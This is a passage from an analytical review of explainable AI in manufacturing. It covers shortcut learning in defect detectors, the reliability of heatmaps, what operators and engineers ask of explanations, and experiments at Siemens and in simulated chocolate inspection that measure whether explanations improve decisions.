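Toothbrushes account for most of PatchCore's drop. Without them, its average falls only from 0.93 to 0.91. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakened the thin bent bristles that mark a defective brush, so the network no longer detected them. This doesn't explain why blurring, which also weakens bristles, then raised the score to 0.98. The toothbrush test set also has only 42 images, according to *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026).

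### How good was the model to begin with?

The F1 scores overstate how well D2Neighbors performed. By the counts in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, 403 of the 503 standard test images for these five products show defects, a far higher share than on any working production line. Flagging every image would therefore give an average F1 of 0.88. D2Neighbors scored only 0.92 before the update, and its average F1 and miss rate suggest that it was flagging roughly half of the sound items, so calling it "right for the wrong reason" is generous. The rise in missed defects is better evidence of harm, because the miss rate doesn't depend on how many sound items are in the test.

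The researchers chose these five products because D2Neighbors had scored above 0.9 on them. Their results show that a model with a good test score can fail after a harmless-looking change, but not how often this happens in factories. Finding the fault also took specialists, who used an explanation technique they had adapted for this kind of model.

Other researchers have exposed similar weaknesses without using explanation methods. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds of MVTec AD images with random textures, and the scores of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, built a harder benchmark that includes changes in lighting. The leading methods they tested averaged below 60% on a measure of how well a model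 outlines defects.

These tests are simpler than tracing frequencies, and a plant could run them on any model, even one whose workings the vendor keeps secret. But they only cover changes that somebody has thought of, and few engineers would think to test the resizing method unless an explanation had already pointed to fine detail.

### What someone had to know

The frequency analysis showed that D2Neighbors relied on fine detail, but it couldn't show that the detail was irrelevant. Judging that required knowing where the detail came from. Wood stripes and toothbrush bristles are part of the product, but much of the noise in the capsule images came from the rough surface under the capsule, and the crude resizing method had added speckle.

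Even fine detail that belongs to the product can be harmless or important. For example, a straight bristle is normal, but a bent one is a defect. The right remedy also depends on which details matter. Blurring worked for these five products, but it would be a poor choice for a plant looking for hairline cracks.

Cameras and software can leave invisible traces in images. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that networks trained on general photographs pick up signs of compression, resizing and the camera model. The networks became more sensitive to compression when the researchers gave each kind of object its own compression setting in the training images. Similarly, if a factory photographs sound parts on the line and defective ones at a repair bench with another camera, a model could learn to recognise the camera rather than the defect.

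Blurring the training images made the networks less sensitive to processing but had little effect on their sensitivity to the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and greyscale conversion reduced both sensitivities. But a plant that inspects for discoloration can't discard colour, so someone who knows the defects has to approve the fix.

Deciding whether there is a fault at all may also take process knowledge. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (2026) examines a dataset of silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips. A model given only the layout of the chips on each wafer, and not which chips had failed, could still partly predict the type of defect (its F1, averaged over the defect types, was 0.38). The paper suggests that manufacturing some layouts may really cause certain defects, or that the link may be an accident of the dataset. A process engineer might be able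 to tell which, but a heatmap would look the same in both cases.

People can also record some of this knowledge in advance. MVTec AD includes outlines of every defect, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) compares them with heatmaps. Its Clever Hans score is the model's detection accuracy minus the agreement between the heatmaps and the outlines. One model detected defective bottles with an accuracy of 95.0 out of 100, but the agreement was only 25.9, so its score was 69.1. In one image, a large contamination lay at the centre of the bottle while the heatmap marked fine detail near the edge. Software can use the score to search for suspicious cases, though a heatmap that marked only the rim of a stain would also count as a mismatch.

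In the resizing study, specialists supplied domain context first by interpreting the explanation, which fits the reader claim, and then by building blur into the models, which fits the model claim. The study did not test the content claim, since its explanations came without notes on the camera, the software or known defects.

### When a heatmap misleads

A heatmap can cover the defect without showing what the decision depended on. Lee (2026), in *Deciding Without Pointing*, tested a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images and scored its maps by how often they ranked a defective pixel above a normal one. Random maps score 0.5, but a fixed bright spot in the middle of every image scored 0.76 on MVTec AD. An inspector could find such a map convincing even though it contains no information about the model.

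A map can also highlight the wrong place when the model uses the right evidence. The model in Lee's study was good at detecting defects, but the attention map from the part that makes the decision scored only 0.39. Detection stayed the same when Lee blocked that part's attention to the image, so the attention shown in the map had almost no effect on the result. Lee also replaced patches of the image with matching patches from sound items, which showed that the decision did depend on the defect.

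*Feature salience* (2026) offers stronger evidence against using heatmaps alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. In the first set, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to identify the animal. In the second, it appeared equally often on both, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark, and their accuracy fell when it stopped being informative.

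The heatmaps barely reflected this difference. Five explanation methods, including versions of the one Kauffmann and colleagues used, gave the watermark about twice the average importance whichever set the network was trained on. Even networks trained without watermarks produced maps that highlighted it. Whether the watermark was informative or merely present in training explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly highlight conspicuous parts of an image. An inspection heatmap might therefore highlight a bright scratch even if the model makes little use of it.

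Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with the explanation methods at their default settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is more favourable and reports that checks with explanations have repeatedly uncovered hidden failures in accurate models. The two positions are compatible if engineers use a heatmap to choose what to test. The case against D2Neighbors is convincing because the model missed more defects when the researchers changed the suspected detail. Pfungst tested Clever Hans in a similar way, by changing what the questioner knew.

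A plant can do the same before it installs a model. It can ask people who know the product and the cameras which of the highlighted features could change, then change those features and count how many defects the model misses. This requires photographs of known defects, which can take a long time to collect on a line that rarely produces them.

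## What do operators and engineers ask for that these methods leave out?

Operators and engineers usually don't see an explanation until someone else has designed it. A few research groups have shown them prototypes or asked what they would want to know before acting on a model's output. The answers are evidence of what users want, which may differ from what would help them decide well.

### Two Swedish control rooms

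Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting dashboard with 14 control-room operators. The engineering company ABB led the work, with the mining company Boliden and the forestry company Södra. Eight operators ran copper flotation, in which air bubbles lift copper minerals out of a slurry of crushed ore. The other six ran a digester, which cooks wood chips into paper pulp. The digester operators' main concern is Kappa, which measures how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains in the pulp.

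For each plant, the researchers trained a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that forecasts series of measurements. The network produces a weight for each input as it runs, so the dashboard could show feature importance without a separate method such as SHAP. The dashboard also showed the forecast, the sensor readings and the precision of past forecasts. The operators said aloud what they thought each part meant.

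Most of them didn't understand the importance display at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly took an important input to be a cause of the predicted change. This caused confusion at the pulp mill, where past Kappa was an important input for predicting Kappa. Recent values often help predict the next ones, but an operator looking for a cause learns nothing from being told that Kappa will be high because it was high before, and can't act on it either.

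The flotation operators could not see why their model used the day of the month, which plays no part in how they run the process. Other operators understood the importance scores but disagreed with how the model weighted its inputs. They may be right to object. The date could stand in for something real, such as a maintenance schedule, but its link to the outcome could also be an accident of the training data, like the horse classifier's copyright tag.

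The precision display caused a different mistake. It used quartiles to show how accurate past forecasts had been, but some operators thought the quartile bands showed the range in which copper recovery or Kappa should stay. Even after the researchers corrected them, the operators generally didn't use the bands to judge a forecast. In production, an operator who mistook the bands for targets might adjust a process that was running well.

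Most participants also believed that the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the result. A few thought it could act on the plant directly, by changing the chemicals in the flotation tanks or the digester's H-factor, which combines cooking time and temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators were thinking of the automatic controls they already use, some of which calculate a dose and apply it. Because of this misunderstanding, an operator might wait for the system to correct a problem, or hold back feedback for fear of upsetting the process. More accurate importance scores wouldn't clear up the misunderstanding, but a statement on the screen that the model only makes forecasts might.

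*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a further test with the same operators. The researchers covered the forecast with paper and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations. Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six flotation operators relied on the explanations. The others looked at the sensors they normally check and predicted where the process was heading. These counts are approximate, because the totals of seven and six don't match the six and eight operators who took part.

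The test therefore provides little evidence of whether the explanations were accurate, and Brorsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less reliable when the task is so close to people's daily work. However, all eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed, and after several follow-up questions the researchers learned that the dashboard was missing sensors the operators normally use. Both papers also note that the sessions took place outside the control room for safety reasons. The operators had no running process to attend to, so the display might be even harder to use on a real shift.

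### What pulp operators chose for themselves

For *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed five pulp-mill operators. They then held workshops where six operators could comment on printed designs and alter, add to or discard them. Finally, three operators who had not taken part before tried a clickable prototype.

The workshop participants had little interest in rating the model's predictions. One said that this kind of feedback "is only useful for the AI", and another expected to tire of it. They preferred a graph where they could enter a planned action, such as a change in the H-factor, and see its effect on the forecast. Changes to a digester typically take several hours to affect Kappa, so operators have to act before they see the results of their last adjustment. One of the three who tried the prototype said that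 "today we guess a lot" and liked the idea of testing an action first.

Operators would also be able to enter outside influences that the model doesn't know about, such as moist wood chips, in the graph. They would then be giving domain context to the software, whereas the content claim is about the software giving it to them. The final design also includes an overview of the sensors and lets operators choose among models, one of which might suit moist chips better than the others.

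The operators were judging a mock-up, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that the graph's predictions would be right. If operators tend to raise the H-factor when Kappa is too high, a model trained on past records could associate the two and wrongly predict that more cooking leaves more lignin. The forecast also covers only 90 minutes, so the graph might end before an adjustment has taken effect.

### Process engineers and development engineers

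*Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026) reports interviews with four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon, where Mević works. The interviews lasted about 15 minutes each and covered virtual metrology, in which a model estimates a property such as film thickness from process data so nobody has to measure it directly. Two were process engineers, who keep production running reliably, and two were development engineers, who work on new recipes (the machine settings for a production step).

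The process engineers mainly wanted to know what was wrong and where to look. They asked which inputs the system used, whether those values were within their limits, and whether it had registered maintenance, a recipe change or a switch to a new product. In the welding example, SHAP could not have shown that nobody had reset the counter. The engineers had little interest in the algorithm. Regular validation runs and alerts when the system needed rechecking would do more to win their trust.

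The development engineers wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm, confidence scores, and some indication of whether the model had enough data for the case at hand. They also wanted to know what would happen if they changed certain parameters. These requests fit their work because a new recipe may use settings that hardly appear in past data. A model's predictions are least reliable for such settings, and a list of each input's contribution does not show this.

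The difference between the roles is plausible, but it is based on interviews with only two people in each role. Even if half of all engineers in each role would mention confidence scores, there would be a one-in-eight chance that both interviewees from one role mentioned them and neither from the other did. Mević and Krivić illustrate each need with a quotation and don't count how many people raised it, so the interviews suggest, but don't establish, that the two roles need separate screens.

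None of the four engineers asked for attribution scores, which Mević and Krivić take as a sign that current methods don't match users' needs. This is weak evidence. AI played almost no part in the engineers' daily work and the interview questions didn't mention attribution, so they were unlikely to ask for it. They did want to know which inputs the system used, and attribution provides part of that information.

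They also wanted a track record, which no explanation can provide. "I would first run AI in parallel with our current human-supervised procedures," one said, and compare the results. Another would gain confidence if the system had predicted correctly over several years. Lower scrap rates would also count in its favour. All four still considered explanations essential. Even with a track record showing how often a model is right, an explanation might help an engineer find the fault when it is wrong.

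One engineer said that "we can't hold the system itself accountable". The interviewees thought management should decide who is responsible before a plant starts using the system, and that AI should begin as a "copilot" that flags anomalies and leaves the decisions to people. An explanation could help an engineer justify a decision afterwards, but it can't determine who is responsible for a ruined batch.

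Some of the other barriers they described have little to do with opacity, such as limited expertise in AI and the difficulty of connecting it to existing systems. They also worried that an autonomous system might make an error nobody noticed. One pointed out that "every machine behaves differently", which makes it hard to monitor everything that matters.

### Production planners

Planners have to judge a whole schedule instead of a single prediction. *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Augsburg, surveyed all 11 planners for a large manufacturer's German plants. The 31 questions covered repairing a schedule when a delivery fails to arrive and the daily planning of future jobs.

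The planned software is an optimiser, which searches for a good schedule instead of learning from examples. SHAP would therefore need a second model trained to imitate the optimiser, which the researchers didn't have. Their early tests also suggested planners would need extensive training to read SHAP output.

Six of the 11 planners said they would not trust a repaired schedule without additional information, and eight said the same of the daily plan, a difference of only two people. These figures are exact for this team but are weak evidence about planners elsewhere. If the 11 were a random sample, the daily-plan result would be consistent with anywhere from about 39% to 94% of all planners holding that view.

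None of the 11 planners would trust a system on its track record alone. For repaired schedules, three also wanted each new schedule described, seven wanted the search explained as well, and one rejected the idea outright. For the daily plan, all 11 would trust a system with a good record as long as it described both the plan and the search.

Eight planners wanted the explanation to cover why a plan breaks a constraint and is still worth using, which was the most popular choice of content. Five wanted to see the constraints themselves, and four wanted the assumptions behind the plan. Seven wanted the three best plans so they could choose. Nine thought information about the search should fit in a tooltip, the small box that appears when the cursor rests on an item.

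Eight planners also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, although the researchers had expected them not to be interested. The two requests may be for different occasions, since a planner could read a full description once and check a short note every day. One planner suggested logging a full account of each search without displaying it.

Constraints and assumptions are useful to planners because planners can check them. Heider and colleagues note that the company's databases are incomplete, so an assumption that usually holds may be wrong on a particular day. For example, a schedule might avoid a production line because the database lists a worker as absent, even though the planner saw her arrive that morning. The planner can reject that reason if the screen shows it, but otherwise has to reconstruct it or accept the schedule on faith. The planners told the researchers that,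 without explanations, they would recheck every plan or ignore the system.

Explanations may not remove every reason for resisting AI. Three of the 11 planners felt that AI already threatened their jobs, and two expected it to become a threat within 10 to 15 years. All 11 still thought it could help with their work.

### When feature importance is what people want

The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook from the 2022–2025 research programme that included the Swedish study. It reports a more favourable result from Germany, where ABB and the energy company LEAG built a dashboard that warns power-plant operators about unusual readings. The operators rated feature importance as the dashboard's most helpful part because it would help them direct a colleague in the field to the source of the problem.

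These operators may have liked what the Swedish ones found confusing because their task was different. A sensor has a location, so a ranked list of sensors suggests where to send somebody, even if it doesn't identify the cause. The flotation and pulp operators wanted to know why a value would rise or fall, which a ranking doesn't show. But a high rating from operators doesn't mean the ranking points to the right sensors. In the water-treatment test, Kernel SHAP's top three sensors were no better than a random choice.

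The power-plant operators also valued similar past cases, especially when they came with logbook entries that suggested a solution. They found it helpful to see the alarms related to an anomaly, which they otherwise have to search for by hand, and to compare a signal with its normal course. But past cases can also confuse people. A later version of the flotation dashboard drew historical trends over current readings, and operators found it hard to tell the two apart.

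Inspectors in electronics manufacturing want to know which inspection criterion a product failed and where the fault is visible. A heatmap can help show where the fault is, but the software can't name the criterion until somebody links the image to the written standard. The guidebook adds that inspectors need to know who labelled the training data and when the model was last updated. It gives no participant numbers for the power-plant or inspection results, so these results carry less weight than those of the more detailed studies.

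Engineers with time to investigate can supply the missing causes themselves. A World Economic Forum article (2023) describes how process experts at a semiconductor factory compared explanations of quality problems with their own knowledge, then designed experiments to confirm the causes.

### Questions and the knowledge behind them

The table lists the main questions from these studies and what somebody would need to know to answer them.

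| Question | Who asks | Knowledge needed | Does feature attribution supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where should I look for the fault? | Process engineers, power-plant operators | Where each sensor is and how faults spread | Partly: it ranks the inputs |
| Why will Kappa rise or fall? | Pulp operators | Causes in the process and their delays | No |
| Has the system registered the maintenance or recipe change? | Process engineers | Maintenance log and recipe history | Only if the event is an input |
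| What happens if I change this setting? | Development engineers, pulp operators | Effects of the change and its permitted range | No |
| Has this happened before, and what solved it? | Power-plant operators | Past cases linked to logbook entries | No |
| Why does this plan break a constraint? | Production planners | Constraints, priorities, stock and deliveries | No |
| Which criterion did this item fail? | Inspectors | The written quality standard | No: a heatmap shows a location at most |
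| How confident is the prediction, and is there enough data? | Development engineers | Past errors and the range of the training data | No |
| Is the system working properly now? | Process engineers | Recent validation results and safety limits | No |
| Who is responsible for a mistake? | Both groups of engineers | Company rules | No |

Answering the first seven questions requires domain context. Answering the next two mainly requires information about the model and its performance, which a maintenance log or a description of the process would not provide. The last is a matter for management. So a plant could add a great deal of domain context and still not give its development engineers the confidence scores they asked for.

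Even for the first seven, the studies support the content claim only as a description of what people say they want. Several of the groups had little experience with such models, and the planners were answering questions about future software, so their preferences could change after a month of daily use.

### Explanations that match what people expect

Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators' trust can grow when explanations include the variables operators consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations". Taken literally, this is an argument for giving operators explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its decision.

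Suppose a model forecasts Kappa mainly from a moisture sensor that has started giving false readings, while the screen highlights the H-factor and the cooking chemicals because operators expect to see them. The explanation looks sensible, so the operators follow the forecast and nobody checks the moisture sensor. The same explanation would look just as sensible if the sensor were working, so it can't help them tell good forecasts from bad ones. A few operators in the Swedish study said they would trust the model less if its forecasts turned out wrong, but that safeguard works only after errors have happened.

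A more defensible design would show the readings that operators normally check as process data and list the model's own inputs separately. Those readings are real evidence about the process, whether or not the model uses them. Operators could compare them with the forecast, and a mismatch might reveal a faulty sensor, an irrelevant input or a pattern they had missed. The labels would have to be very clear, since the EXPLAIN Project found that operators often don't distinguish between a model and the software that explains it.

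Letting operators choose between models, as in the pulp operators' design, carries a similar risk. Hashmati and colleagues expect operators to choose the inaccurate models less and less often, until others replace them. But if operators prefer the model whose sensors look most familiar, the most popular model may not be the most accurate. A mill could check this by comparing each model's forecasts with the Kappa it later measures.

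## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Operators and planners have said what they want from an explanation, but few researchers have measured whether explanations improve factory staff's decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment, which took place at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021.

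### Circuit boards at Siemens

The 48 workers in the experiment had an average of 13.8 years' experience and knew the products well. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject the same 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board. 28 of the photographs showed a defect, such as a missing or wrong component.

A model gave each photograph a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it made them. They then randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a sound one.

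Since 86% of the boards were sound, a worker could have been right 86% of the time by approving everything. Senoner and colleagues therefore measured balanced accuracy, which gives sound and defective boards equal weight:

½ × (sound boards approved / 172 + defective boards rejected / 28).

Approving everything would score only 50%.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
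| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. The difference in speed was not statistically significant. Because the researchers assigned the displays at random and knew the right answers, this is good evidence that the heatmaps caused the improvement. The task was realistic, with real product images and an interface modelled on the factory's own, although defects were more common than in the workers' normal job.

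### Where the improvement came from

Senoner and colleagues explain the improvement in two ways. Workers with heatmaps were more likely to follow the model when it was right, and more likely to overrule it when it was wrong. The figures support both explanations, but almost all of the gain came from workers following correct predictions more often.

The model alone found 26 of the 28 defects (92.9%). Its balanced accuracy of 95.6% implies that it also wrongly flagged three of the 172 sound boards. It therefore made only five mistakes, so the rates at which workers overruled its wrong predictions are based on just five photographs.

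On average, a worker who saw only the score overruled about 13 of the model's 195 correct verdicts and accepted 0.7 of its five wrong ones. With the heatmap, a worker overruled about 3 correct verdicts and accepted about 0.2 wrong ones. The heatmap therefore reduced the number of correct verdicts overruled by about ten per worker, but the number of wrong verdicts accepted by only about 0.5.

The workers without heatmaps were too sceptical of the model. They scored 88.6%, but would have matched the model's 95.6% by accepting every verdict. Those with heatmaps scored only 0.7 points more than the model on average and found practically the same share of defects. Most of them (73.1%) beat the model, but its high score meant that nobody could beat it by more than 4.4 points.

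This result is a strong argument for adding heatmaps in a plant that already shows inspectors an unexplained score. It is a weaker argument for keeping inspectors in the process, because on these boards they added little to the model's own performance. Senoner and colleagues point out that dust or a change in lighting can always cause new mistakes, which inspectors might catch. But the experiment didn't include such a change, so it doesn't show how well inspectors would catch those mistakes.

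The experiment also can't separate the value of an explanation from the value of knowing the model's track record, because no group was told that the model classified 97.5% of the boards correctly. If they had known, the workers without heatmaps might have overruled it less often and gained much of the same benefit.

Another possibility is that the heatmap helped mainly as a search aid. With ten seconds per board, knowing where to look for a small missing component is useful, even if the heatmap reveals little about the model's reasoning.

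### The role of expertise

The Siemens study also bears on the claim that people reading an explanation need domain knowledge. Senoner and colleagues write that non-experts typically can't use explanations as well as experts because they lack this knowledge. They tested this by repeating the circuit-board task with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

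The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points for the online participants and 7.7 points for the factory workers. It raised defect detection by 11.3 and 11.0 points, respectively. Given the uncertainty in both estimates of balanced accuracy, the workers' true gain could be anywhere from about 4 points smaller to 7 points larger than the online participants'. The results therefore give little support to the idea that the benefit depends on knowing the product.

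However, the task may have required little domain knowledge. Anyone who has seen a complete board can recognise a missing component once a heatmap highlights the gap. Experience probably matters more when a deviation may be harmless, as with the stripes in wood, or when someone has to decide how to fix the cause of a defect.

Expertise made more difference in an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025). Wrong AI suggestions misled people in general, but laypeople followed them more often than tutors when they came with highlighted text or no explanation. When the AI gave only written reasons, the two groups didn't differ significantly. How well expertise protects people from bad advice may therefore depend on how the advice is presented.

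Senoner and colleagues ran a companion experiment in 2024 with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists with and without them found the same share of lesions, 90.4%. Heatmaps made the radiologists more likely to follow correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) but less likely to overrule wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). By the same calculation as before, this model also made only five mistakes, so the difference in overruling is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that heatmaps made radiologists agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right.

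Extra agreement can still pay when the model is usually right. Let *q* be the model's accuracy, *a* the increase in how often people follow its correct predictions and *b* the increase in how often they follow its wrong ones. The share of correct decisions then changes by

*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*.

The radiologists' model was right about 45 of the 50 images, so the change was 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 8 points. An explanation that merely persuades people can improve results when the model is good. With the same *a* and *b*, the same explanation would make results worse if the model's accuracy fell below about 42%. A factory model's accuracy could easily be that low on a new type of defect while remaining high overall.

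### A box around the wrong chocolate bar

These calculations account only for whether the model's verdict is right, but a heatmap can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested this in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, using two simulations of inspection in a chocolate factory.

Each experiment had 30 participants from a university's volunteer pool, with an average age of about 25. In every trial, they first read a message stating whether the AI had judged a mould of 81 chocolate bars to be faulty or okay. They then saw a photograph of the mould and had five seconds to make their own decision. In one block of trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had judged the mould faulty. In another block, participants saw the message but no box.

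The researchers simulated the AI, writing its messages and placing the boxes by hand to control how often each kind of outcome occurred. The table shows the participants' error rates without and with boxes.

| Outcome | Share of trials | What the system did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 47% | Reported a real fault and put the box on it | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
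| Misplaced highlight | 10% | Reported a real fault but put the box on a sound bar | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Miss | 10% | Called a faulty mould okay, with no box | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | 23% | Called a sound mould okay, with no box | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |
| False alarm | 10% | Called a sound mould faulty and put the box on a sound bar | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |

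Only the changes for correct detections and misplaced highlights were statistically significant. Both were larger in the second experiment, where the task was harder. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, and participants made errors on 4% of the air bubbles but 45% of the fractures. The second used only fractures, on a mould with even lighting. People apparently relied more on the boxes when the faults were hard to see, so accurate boxes helped them more and misplaced ones misled them more.

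Müller and colleagues also tracked the participants' eyes. When the box was in the wrong place, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould than they did without a box (0.7 seconds instead of 1.2 in the first experiment, and 1.6 instead of 2.6 in the second). As a result, they looked at the real fault in fewer trials (75.5% instead of 85.8% in the first experiment, and 53.6% instead of 74.9% in the second). Few participants gave up searching altogether, and search times varied widely from person to person.

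Participants seem to have checked the boxed area, found a bar with no fault and concluded that the AI was wrong about the whole mould. The AI had correctly classified the mould as faulty, so anyone who simply believed it would have been right every time. Over-reliance usually means accepting a wrong verdict, but these participants relied too much on the explanation and rejected a correct verdict because of it.

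The same habit helped them with false alarms. In the second experiment, boxes cut their average response time to false alarms from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds without causing more errors. To participants, a false alarm looks the same as a misplaced highlight until somebody finds the real fault.

Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation, in which case training might help. But participants may also have been saving effort, since checking one bar is much quicker than searching 81. If so, better highlights would help more than training. *The EXPLAIN guidebook* recommends evaluating a model's performance separately from the accuracy of its explanations, which would at least reveal inaccurate explanations before inspectors encounter them.

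### How both results can hold

The chocolate experiments are consistent with the Siemens result. Across all trials, boxes reduced the error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. Accepting every AI message would have led to errors in 20% of trials. In the second, harder experiment, people therefore did worse than the AI when they had no boxes and better when they had them, the same pattern as at Siemens.

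Whether highlights help on balance depends on how often they are wrong. Consider only the faulty moulds that the AI correctly reported. In the second experiment, a box in the right place lowered the error rate by 30.8 points, while one in the wrong place raised it by 24.8 points. If *m* is the share of these boxes in the wrong place, boxes reduce errors overall as long as

(1 − *m*) × 30.8 > *m* × 24.8,

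which holds when *m* is below about 55%. The same calculation for the first experiment gives 58%. The actual share was about 18% in both, well within the range where boxes help.

These thresholds assume that people would react to each box the same way however often boxes were wrong, but they would probably learn to ignore an unreliable system. Averages can also hide a serious weakness. If a plant's highlights are usually right but consistently miss one type of defect, inspectors may keep letting that defect through even though the model has detected it.

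Something similar may have happened on a small scale at Siemens. Workers who saw heatmaps each missed about two of the 28 defects. They hardly ever accepted the model's mistakes, so nearly all the defects they missed must have been ones the model had flagged. Misplaced heatmaps could explain this, but so could time pressure or defects that were hard to recognise even with the right spot marked.

Most plants probably don't know how often their heatmaps highlight the wrong area. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) criticises industrial inspection papers for showing heatmaps that mark the right region without checking whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. That check matters to an engineer who wants to understand the model, but an inspector has more need to know whether the highlight covers the defect. A plant can measure this by comparing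 the highlights with outlines of real defects, like those in MVTec AD.

The experiments also had far more defects than a normal production line. Faults appeared in two-thirds of the chocolate moulds and 14% of the circuit boards. When defects are rare, most highlights may be false alarms, as in the earlier example where one flagged part in eleven was defective. An inspector who has just dismissed ten highlights on sound parts might dismiss the eleventh too quickly. Neither study tested this, and Müller and colleagues call for experiments with fewer faults.

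### Evidence from other tasks

The Siemens result is more favourable than most. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024), who also led the chocolate experiments, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of the 47 that compared people with and without heatmaps, 55% found that heatmaps helped, 30% found that they hurt performance, and 70% found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study could find several of these effects.

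Whether heatmaps helped depended on the task. When people had to classify the image themselves, as inspectors do, heatmaps rarely helped, and only when the AI was right. When people had to judge the AI instead, heatmaps tended to help more if the AI was wrong. Heatmaps helped most consistently in detecting models that rely on irrelevant features.

Müller also found that heatmaps usually didn't help experts with medical images or sonar images of mines. The circuit-board task may have suited heatmaps better because a defect has a definite location, and the review suggests that heatmaps help most when the main task is to locate something. But evidence on experts is thin, since fewer than 9% of the reviewed studies used domain experts and only one examined how their level of expertise changed the effect.

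The reduced search in the chocolate experiments also appeared in a predictive-maintenance task. Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, asked ten people to make 20 decisions each about the production of textile fibres. Only some of them saw a map of which sensor data had influenced the model. Those with the map trusted the model more and looked at the data less. Their decisions were slightly closer to an expert's.

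With only ten people in two groups, the difference in decisions could easily be due to chance. More trust combined with less attention to the sensor data is still a warning sign, because those data would reveal a mistake. If the study had measured only trust with a questionnaire, the same result would have looked like a success.

A larger industrial experiment also found that a display can feel easier to use without leading to better decisions. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a chatbot based on a language model for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot reduced their perceived workload and helped them finish the simpler tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex.

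Neither display led to consistently more accurate decisions. Figliè and colleagues compared two ways of accessing data, not explained and unexplained predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations work. It does show that a plant can't assume operators make better decisions with a system just because they report that it takes less effort. Participants did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions, and the researchers recommend combining it with charts and evidence that users can check.

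### Causes and recommended actions on a press line

None of these experiments tests the claim that the explanation itself should contain domain context. The heatmaps and boxes showed where a fault might be, but not its cause, the machine's recent history or what to do next. Apak (2026) comes closer to testing it in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, a study of maintenance decisions on a press line at a car manufacturer.

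The study had only three operators, who worked at a simulated control panel. The model was trained on a month of data from a large hydraulic press, including oil temperature, piston pressure and vibration. One version of the panel showed only warnings and standard error codes. The other also showed causes, how confident the model was and recommended corrective actions. Each operator dealt with four anomalies in each version, for a total of 12 decisions per version.

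Apak recorded response times, correct decisions, workload and trust, but doesn't give the measured values. Operators reportedly put more effort into interpreting the plain warnings, and their trust in those warnings varied more. With the fuller explanations, their trust was reportedly more balanced and they were more aware of the situation. In a table, Apak rates the explained system best on nearly every point, but labels the table a "conceptual comparison", so the ratings aren't measurements from the experiment.

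Even with more operators, the results would be hard to interpret. The same anomalies appeared in both versions, so operators could have recognised them the second time. The fuller panel also added causes, confidence and recommended actions together, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish. Operators who make better decisions because the screen tells them what to do may not understand the cause or be able to spot a bad recommendation.

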